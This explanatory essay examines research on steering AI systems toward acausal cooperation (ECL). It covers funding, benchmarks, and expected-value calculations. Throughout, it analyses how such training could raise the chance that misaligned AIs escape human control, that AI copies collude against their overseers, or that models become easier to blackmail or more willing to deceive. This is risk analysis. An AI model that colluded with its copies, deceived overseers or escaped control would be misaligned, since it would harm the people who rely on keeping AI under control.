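Around the end of 2025, before the team had drawn on the donations, Nguyen reported that it had shifted its focus to conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those in philosophy. Many of the team's plans relied on AI assistants to do acausal research, and the researchers wanted assistants that were good enough as early as possible. By August 2026 all three worked at Redwood Research, where Cooper and colleagues published a set of conceptual reasoning benchmarks in collaboration with Anthropic.

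Oesterheld's team is still keenly interested in the original aim of making acausal interactions go well, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship. But the team expects only a small minority of fellows to have the right skills for projects on the subject.

### What other safety work loses

The project raised $80,050, which is tiny by the standards of the field. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) puts spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the donations equal at most about 0.08% of one year's spending. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* mentions a single AI safety grant of $160 million, about 2,000 times as much as the project raised.

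The donations leave out whatever the researchers' employers paid them, so counting people is more informative. In June 2026 Nguyen co-wrote *PSA*, a post arguing that hardly anyone works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and mentioned that she doesn't either. A commenter thought this overstated and guessed that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. If there are 300, the three researchers equal 1% of that number, and even they now spend much of their time on conceptual reasoning. A few other people study acausal questions occasionally. For example, *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) reported work from a MATS fellowship. But even ten full-time researchers would equal only about 3%.

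These comparisons wrongly treat researchers as interchangeable. Oesterheld also came up with safe Pareto improvements, which could make conflict between AI systems much less destructive even if no AI ever considers a distant civilisation. The proposal mentioned them only as a possible later focus. Few people could replace him on that work, so the field may lose more when he spends a year on acausal questions than when an average researcher does.

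AI companies can also make and check only so many changes to a model's training before releasing it, so a request about decision theory competes with requests to make the model more honest or easier to monitor. The team's methods, such as system prompts and instructions for the people who rate answers, could take little effort to try. But the company would then have to test whether the change had made its model easier to blackmail or its copies more likely to collude, which could take much more work.

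This effort may achieve nothing. Thomas Larsen, one of the project's funders, thought it somewhat likely that the team would make no progress, because acausal interactions are so hard to think about. He also called the work "sign uncertain", meaning success might do more harm than good. He funded it anyway because he thought some people should work on the subject and trusted this team to be thoughtful about the trade-offs. Everyone he asked for a reference was positive. When fewer people donated than he had expected, he gave the project the rest of his budget.

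Larsen's other reason was that the project had few potential funders. He was a regrantor, meaning that Manifund gave him a budget to award to others. According to Manifund, regrantors can support opportunities that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, sees but can't fund, for example because of reputational risk. Larsen wrote that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, doesn't fund this type of work. If his budget was meant for neglected projects, the money would probably otherwise have gone to another neglected project rather than to mainstream alignment research.

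The two doubts Larsen raised need different answers. Many research projects fail, and a large enough benefit from the few that succeed can justify the ones that don't. But if success could be harmful, a larger effect is not necessarily better, and a more productive team could do more damage. A thoughtful team reduces this danger only if it can recognise a harmful intervention before persuading a company to use it.

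Paul Christiano roughly guessed that learning all the answers about ECL might be worth 5–10% as much as learning all the answers about alignment, and later called some of the guesses behind that figure too low. If he is right, having 1% of the headcount work on ECL is not excessive unless each researcher makes progress at least five to ten times more slowly on it than on alignment. But he was imagining answers that were certain to be correct. Researchers who reached a wrong answer and convinced a company of it could leave everyone worse off than if they had never studied the question.

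### Whether the work can wait

The team believes work on decision theory can't wait, partly because an early leaning towards causal decision theory (CDT) might persist in later AI systems. If the work could wait, people could leave it to more capable AI assistants and spend today's effort on alignment.

Early AI systems may also influence what people believe about decision theory. Most people know little about it and don't hold firm views, and will find it much easier to ask a language model than an expert. If early models favour CDT, their users may come to favour it too, even if they have never heard the term "decision theory", and some of those users will train later models.

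The team expects a leaning toward causal decision theory to arise by accident. The theory is one of the leading ones among philosophers, traditional game theory assumes it, and training with several agents can reward it. AI companies give the subject little attention, so they might not notice the leaning.

The argument is strongest for misaligned systems. Nobody can retrain an AI once it has escaped human control, so developers must influence how it treats other agents before then. People who keep control of an aligned AI would have more time to influence it, though they might never ask it to consider distant agents.

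Part of the case has weakened since 2025. The team expected AI systems to remain worse at decision theory than at persuasion or prediction, and feared that the systems would face acausal interactions before they could handle them competently. The best model now answers almost every question correctly on DTBench, the team's own test. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than bargaining with an unknown civilisation, but the predicted gap has not appeared on this test.

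In an online discussion of ECL, Wei Dai doubted that people could solve decision theory well enough in time, citing the many open problems and the apparent pace of research. He would not be comfortable letting an AI use a human-specified theory to decide whether or how to take part in ECL. He would rather make AI systems philosophically competent and let them solve decision theory before they make such decisions.

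Nguyen agreed with much of this. She said she was not fully committed to the agenda at the time, partly because the existing ideas for influencing AI systems did not excite her. But she didn't want others to give up on the subject for that reason, since the first people to work on alignment had no great ideas either. The team later turned to conceptual reasoning, which brought it much closer to what Dai had recommended.

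Dai's plan depends on the AI keeping an open mind. If an early leaning can survive any amount of further thought, a very competent AI might just produce better arguments for the theory it started with. The plan also offers little protection against a misaligned AI that takes over before anyone has made it philosophically competent.

However, if early leanings last, early mistakes will last too. Suppose an irreversible intervention has a 60% chance of being worth 100 units and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Intervening now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units on average. Suppose also that waiting would reveal whether the intervention is good, but the probability that developers could still make it would be only w. Waiting is worth 60w units on average, so it is better if w is above about 33%. If the intervention were 90% likely to be good, waiting would be better only if w were above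 about 89%.

For an AI that is about to escape, w is close to zero, so developers who expect the intervention to do more good than harm should not wait. For an AI that humans will go on controlling, w may be high. In both cases there is a reason to do the research early, because it could show whether the intervention is good without permanently changing a system. Changing how models are trained is much harder to justify while the odds are close to even.

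### The costs of publicity and discretion

Publishing acausal research can spread harmful ideas. An essay that explains how to exploit an EDT agent helps anyone who wants to exploit one, and AI systems may later learn from it. A company might read that CDT could make copies of an AI system less likely to conspire, then train all its systems towards CDT without considering the drawbacks. Trying to suppress an idea can also backfire, as it did when Yudkowsky deleted the post about Roko's basilisk.

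The team decided not to communicate much in public because its work is so esoteric. It thought it might publicly support some intermediate goals that make sense to people who have never heard of acausal trade. One was for a model to check whether its advice would do harm if every instance gave it. Presenting goals this way avoids spreading stranger ideas, but people who hear only the everyday reason for a change cannot judge the researchers' main reason for wanting it.

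Discretion also makes mistakes harder to find. Much of the case for funding the work immediately depended on the team's detailed argument that it was urgent, but that argument was available only on request. Larsen relied on references from people he trusted in the same small field, who may share the team's assumptions. By contrast, Dai and DiGiovanni raised their doubts about ECL in public, so anyone who disagreed could answer.

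The lack of scrutiny would matter more if the team succeeded. A few researchers and their contacts at an AI company could then influence how a model with millions of users reasons about other agents, and few outsiders would know that anyone had made a choice. The team has since become somewhat more open. Nguyen wrote in her progress report that it had drafted 10 to 15 posts explaining the field to newcomers.

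### What other safety work gains

Some of the team's effort now benefits researchers with no interest in acausal reasoning. The team's main benchmark, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings are close to those of the human experts. Another benchmark tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns two claims together a higher probability than one of them alone. Cooper and colleagues combine these benchmarks with their decision theory test into an index. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scores 73.6 on it, and they estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91.

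Safety researchers could use models that are better at this kind of reasoning. Cooper and colleagues point out that much safety work concerns AI systems more capable than any human, which have no good precedent, and that people may have to get some things right the first time. Models usually learn best from tasks with quick and reliable feedback, so ordinary training may neglect the skill. Other organisations have begun to use the results, and Epoch AI now lists models' LMCA scores.

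Better reasoning could also help a misaligned AI take control, as WX argues in *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*. WX asks why the team's work should favour safety, and the team answers that capabilities research depends less on conceptual reasoning than safety research does. Nguyen published a post in favour of improving conceptual reasoning in September 2026, and Cooper, Oesterheld and others followed in October with *A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* on Redwood Research's blog.

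The comparison with capabilities research does not fully answer WX, because an AI planning a takeover also can't practise and may have to succeed on its first attempt. WX suggests measuring whether models that improve at, say, probabilistic consistency also become more willing or able to deceive. Researchers could then concentrate on the abilities that favour safety.

The by-product may also influence which decision theory models favor, because Claude models' skill at decision theory correlates closely with rejecting causal decision theory (CDT). If better reasoning leads models to reject CDT, improving their conceptual reasoning would advance the team's original aim without any training in acausal cooperation. Funders who like the benchmarks but think acausal reasoning might be harmful would therefore run some risk of encouraging it by supporting the benchmarks.

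## Estimating whether the net effect is positive

People who study acausal cooperation mostly expect it to do more good than harm, but have published little to support that. In March 2024, Chi Nguyen wrote that some of those who had thought hardest about the subject believed that getting future AI systems to take part in ECL could be very beneficial and reasonably tractable. She added that no single report examined the case in depth; she had started one but set it aside.

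Nguyen tends to think that more acausal cooperativeness is good whether or not humans keep control of AI. But she would rather make AI systems better at decision theory than push them towards particular views, because nobody knows which theory is correct or what the full consequences of each would be. She treats this competence as part of making AI systems wiser, and she is unsure whether wiser systems would be good or bad if humans lost control of them. She is therefore unsure whether her preferred intervention would help in that case, even though she tends to think more cooperativeness would.

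In their Manifund proposal, Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld expect large positive effects even if the AI is misaligned. Their funder, Thomas Larsen, said it was uncertain whether the net effect would be positive. In the Forethought article, Finnveden thinks research on shaping AI personalities is about three times as exciting, rather than 100 times, if it can influence traits such as decision theory and spitefulness as well as corrigibility.

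*Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) presents a simple model, built partly to compare work on cooperation between AIs with work on alignment. Readers can run it with their own numbers. In a follow-up, Soto added ECL, because our choice between the two may be evidence about what other civilisations have chosen.

### How much ECL adds

Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* contains the most explicit published calculation. He guesses that if we accept ECL, we should place about 1.5 to 10 times as much value on making misaligned AI treat alien civilisations better.

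He compares helping our own values by x units with helping the values of a random distant civilisation by 1 unit. Let v be the overlap between our values and a given civilisation's, from 0 to 1, and let f be the average of v. Without ECL, helping a random civilisation is worth f to us, so we should help ourselves only if x is greater than f.

With ECL, our choice is also evidence about theirs. Let c be the probability that a given civilisation makes the matching choice because of its correlation with us. If we help ourselves, each civilisation is more likely to help itself, and across all of them this is worth x times the sum of c × v. If we help a random civilisation, each is more likely to do the same, which is worth f times the sum of c. Helping a random civilisation is therefore worth more than before by a factor of

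sum of c ÷ sum of (c × v) = 1 + k(1 − f)/f.

Here k is the ratio of two weighted averages of our influence on civilisations. The numerator weights each civilisation by how little its values overlap with ours, and the denominator by how much they overlap. If our choices were equally strong evidence about every civilisation's choices, k would be 1.

Finnveden estimates f at about 18%. He gives a one-third chance that he will end up with simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and supposes that a third of the relevant civilisations would share them. If he instead ends up with complex values, he would count benefits to the relevant civilisations at 10% of benefits to his own. He says he is pretty clueless about k and guesses one third. These estimates give a multiplier of about 2.5, but other inputs give very different results.

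| Average overlap, f | k = 1/3 | k = 1/10 | k = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 18% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 4% | 9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 34 | 11 | 2 |

The multipliers are largest for people who would otherwise care very little about aliens. With k at one third, someone whose f is 1% values help to a random civilisation at 0.34 of help to her own side, up from 0.01. Someone whose f is 18% goes from 0.18 to 0.45, so he still cares more despite the smaller multiplier. Finnveden says in *Implications of ECL* that his range depends heavily on the intuition that we would care a bit about alien values anyway.

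If DiGiovanni is right that agents are much more strongly correlated with those who share their values, k could be a hundredth or less. ECL would then add about 5% at Finnveden's value of f. A reader of Finnveden's post questioned one of the two sources he cites on k. That source argues for acting as if we are correlated with agents that aren't exact copies of us, but such agents could still share our values.

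Finnveden leaves out civilisations ruled by misaligned AIs. He thinks they are about as numerous as the others and that the case for cooperating with them is weaker, so including them would at most double the result.

The multiplier can't establish whether developers should instil acausal reasoning. It applies to a class of interventions that includes making AIs less spiteful and preventing rash early commitments, and Finnveden doesn't estimate how valuable these were before accounting for ECL. He mentions making misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL as another candidate but doesn't pursue it. Someone who cares 2.5 times as much about distant civilisations must also give harm to them 2.5 times as much weight.

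### A break-even calculation

The numbers from here on are invented to illustrate how the benefits and risks combine. If a future under human control is worth 1, a future under misaligned AI is worth 0.1, and each has a 50% chance, the expected value is 0.55.

Suppose training an AI to cooperate acausally makes the misaligned future better by 0.01. If the probability of that future stays at 0.5, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. But the training could also raise the chance of losing control, because instances that treat one another's choices as linked may find it easier to act against their overseers. Moving from human control to misaligned AI lowers the value of the future from 1 to 0.11, a loss of 0.89. An increase of 0.005/0.89, or 0.56 percentage points, in the chance of losing control would therefore cancel the gain.

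The training may also expose the AI to threats that it would otherwise have ignored, and some threateners will carry them out. If a threat does harm of size 10, meaning ten times as bad as a human-controlled future is good, an extra 0.05% chance of that harm lowers the expected value by 0.005, which is enough to cancel the gain.

| Benefit in the misaligned future | Expected gain | Rise in chance of losing control that cancels it | Extra chance of a harm of 10 that cancels it |
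|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.56 points | 0.05% |
| 0.025 | 0.0125 | 1.4 points | 0.125% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.25 points | 0.5% |

The middle row multiplies the first benefit by Finnveden's 2.5, and the last row multiplies it by 10, the top of his range. In the last row, the misaligned future is now worth 0.2, so losing control reduces the value of the future by 0.8 rather than the original 0.9. Using 0.9 for every lost future would instead give 5.6 points.

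The two risks add together, so if the benefit is 0.01, a rise of 0.28 points plus an extra 0.025% chance of the harm is enough to cancel it.

Advocates would object that the calculation includes no benefit from acausal cooperation in futures where humans keep control. If cooperation also adds 0.01 to those futures, the expected gain doubles to 0.01 and the break-even rise increases to 1.1 points.

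### Which inputs decide the sign

The size of the benefit matters most, and it depends on several guesses. The conditions for ECL must all hold, we must care about the agents the AI helps, and the training must survive any changes the AI makes to itself after escaping. Only the improvement over what the AI would have done anyway counts, and the strongest models already reject CDT when asked. If half of all misaligned AIs would have cooperated without special training, the benefit is half as large.

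The result depends on the initial chance of losing control. If that chance is 10% instead of 50%, there are fewer misaligned futures to improve, so the gain from the first benefit falls to 0.001 and a rise of 0.11 percentage points in the chance of losing control cancels it. If the initial chance is 90%, the break-even rise is 1 percentage point. People who think humans will probably lose control therefore have more reason to favour the intervention, as long as they think it would barely change that chance.

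No realistic experiment could measure a rise that small. Even with a perfect simulation in which AIs took over half the time, developers would need about 125,000 runs with the training and as many without it to detect an increase to 50.56% by the usual statistical standards. They have no such simulation. They can test whether copies collude in artificial tasks, but they would still have to guess how much more likely a real takeover is if copies collude in those tasks.

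The value of the misaligned future is also disputed. In one online exchange, a participant guessed that perhaps half of it comes from acausal trade and half from what the AI itself values. Another replied that the total could well be negative, which was his best guess. If the misaligned future is worth −0.5 instead of 0.1, losing control does more harm, and the break-even rise is 0.34 points instead of 0.56. Changing the benefit by a factor of ten has a larger effect. But if trade provides half the value, a theory that makes trade possible could be worth far more than 0.01.

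Estimating the expected harm from threats means multiplying a tiny probability by a harm with no clear upper limit. The first participant also guessed that the worst use of a given amount of computing power is perhaps five times as bad as the best use is good. If a human-controlled future used all its resources on the best things, a harm of 10, meaning ten times as bad as that future is good, would take twice those resources. A distant threatener might have that much, since it might control far more than we ever will. But nobody can say whether the extra chance of such a harm is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

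A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* shows how this kind of ignorance can make a whole estimate uncertain. In the commenter's example, there is a 90% chance that acausal influence is impossible, in which case an action is worth 10²⁰. There is a 10% chance that it is possible, in which case the action is worth somewhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹, and we can't narrow the range. The expected value then lies between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. The ordinary benefit of 10²⁰ is too small to matter, even though acausal influence is nine times as likely to be impossible as possible.

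The commenter assumes that we can compare stakes across decision theories on one scale. Someone who rejects such comparisons may still be deeply uncertain about the net effect, depending on how she handles doubt about which theory is right. Someone willing to make a single best guess about everything will get an answer, but she might change it after more thought.

### For people with other priorities

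Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering would use different inputs. Suppose she assigns −1 to a human-controlled future and −1.5 to a misaligned one, based on the suffering in each. If acausal cooperation prevents 0.01 units of suffering in the misaligned future, the gain is again 0.005. Losing control is then only 0.49 worse than keeping it, so she can accept a rise of about 1 percentage point in the probability of losing control, almost twice as much as before.

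Threats look much worse to her. An ordinary future may contain little suffering compared with what someone could create on purpose, so she might count the same executed threat as a harm of 100 on her scale. An extra 0.005% chance of that harm would then cancel the gain. If she expects misaligned AI to produce no more suffering than people would, she doesn't count losing control as a harm, and whether the net effect is positive depends only on threats.

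ECL could push other people in her direction. Finnveden supposes that ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, and that you are half as strongly correlated with them. Reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable to you. If the harm of 10 consisted of suffering and the benefit did not, an extra 0.01% chance of that harm would cancel the gain, instead of the 0.05% needed before.

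Most of the benefit disappears for someone who gives no weight to distant agents. According to a reply on *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, people who don't care what happens beyond the region we can affect have much less reason to act on ECL, though simulations or cooperation with future AIs on Earth might still give them some. If the benefit is zero, any rise in the chance of losing control makes the intervention a bad one.

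Such a person might still value the small utopia that Finnveden thinks a misaligned AI could leave us as part of a trade. Suppose she cares only about people on Earth, and assigns a value of 1 to human control, 0 to extinction and 0.5 to the small utopia. If acausal reasoning raises the chance of the utopia by two percentage points when humans lose control, the gain is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005, the same as in the first calculation.

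Acausal reasoning may also have a benefit that doesn't depend on aliens existing. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a distant galaxy after an intelligence explosion. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of her own simulations at 100 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1, whoever owns it. If she considers only her own galaxy, she chooses the simulations. But if all million choose the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 instead of 100. An EDT owner would choose it if that raised each other owner's chance of doing so by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Forethought tentatively concludes that the argument favours encouraging ECL, along with spreading power widely and improving people's ability to coordinate. This benefit arises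 only in futures that humans control, so it isn't a reason to train AIs that might escape human control to reason acausally.

*Acausal normalcy* argues that acausal considerations aren't particularly dominant for most common views of AI safety. At most, they slightly strengthen the case for values that people already broadly accept, such as honesty and nonviolence. On this view, they don't solve the problem of survival or make it less important, so the benefit would be small for almost everyone.

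### Comparing versions of the intervention

If a weaker version of the training halves the benefit and both risks, the net effect is about half as large but has the same sign. A different version turns a loss into a gain only if it reduces the risks more than the benefit.

The table applies the earlier calculation to four versions, again with invented inputs. A human-controlled future is worth 1,000 in these units, so the first gain of 0.005 becomes 5.

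| Version | Gain in misaligned futures | Cost from losing control more often | Cost from executed threats | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to cooperate | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| Competence only | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Cooperation with resistance to threats | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| CDT for selected systems only | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | +0.1 |

The first row assumes that the inclination raises the chance of losing control by 0.3 percentage points and the chance of an executed threat by 0.03%.

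Instilling competence without inclination brings less of the benefit because some systems will understand ECL and reject it. The table is based on the assumption that better reasoning also protects systems from blackmail, but a system that understands correlations better might find it easier to collude. Competence may also affect inclination, since models that do better on decision theory questions also tend to reject CDT. If that link is causal, the outcomes in the second row could be much like those in the first.

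Inclination without competence can also cause problems. Chan, commenting on someone else's experiment that found superrational tendencies in language models, points out that a model may be exploited if it simply expects other models to reason as it does and cooperate. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. A naive cooperator might therefore produce less benefit than assumed in the first row, which is a reason to teach competence even to a system that is meant to cooperate.

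In the table, the gain from cooperation is a tenth smaller when it is paired with resistance to threats, because a system that refuses threats will sometimes refuse a good offer by mistake. Surrogate goals would help by making executed threats less harmful. If they reduced the harm from 10 to 1, cancelling the original gain would take an extra 0.5% chance of an executed threat, ten times as much as before.

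Giving CDT to selected systems could remove much of the benefit of acausal reasoning, because developers would choose the systems that could do the most harm, and those are also the most likely to escape and meet other civilisations. The table is based on the assumption that half of the misaligned futures come from systems with CDT, which removes half of the benefit and half of the exposure to distant threats. If nearly all of the misaligned futures came from such systems, developers would have removed acausal cooperation from nearly all the futures in which it was meant to serve as a backup.

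The ranking is only as reliable as the inputs. If every benefit were twice as large, simply inclining systems to cooperate would rank above competence, with a net gain of 4.4 compared with 2.6. If every benefit were a tenth as large, all four versions would do net harm, and the strongest inclination would do the most.

Delay has value because of this uncertainty. Suppose the −0.7 in the first row is the average of two equally likely values for the inclination, +5.0 and −6.4. If research will show which is correct, and there is a 20% chance that developers can still act on the answer, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 5.0 = 0.5. That is better than acting now in the first row and slightly worse than teaching competence. Developers who expect the AI to escape before the research is finished should choose the version they think has the best net effect, or leave the AI's decision theory alone if they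 think no version has a positive one.
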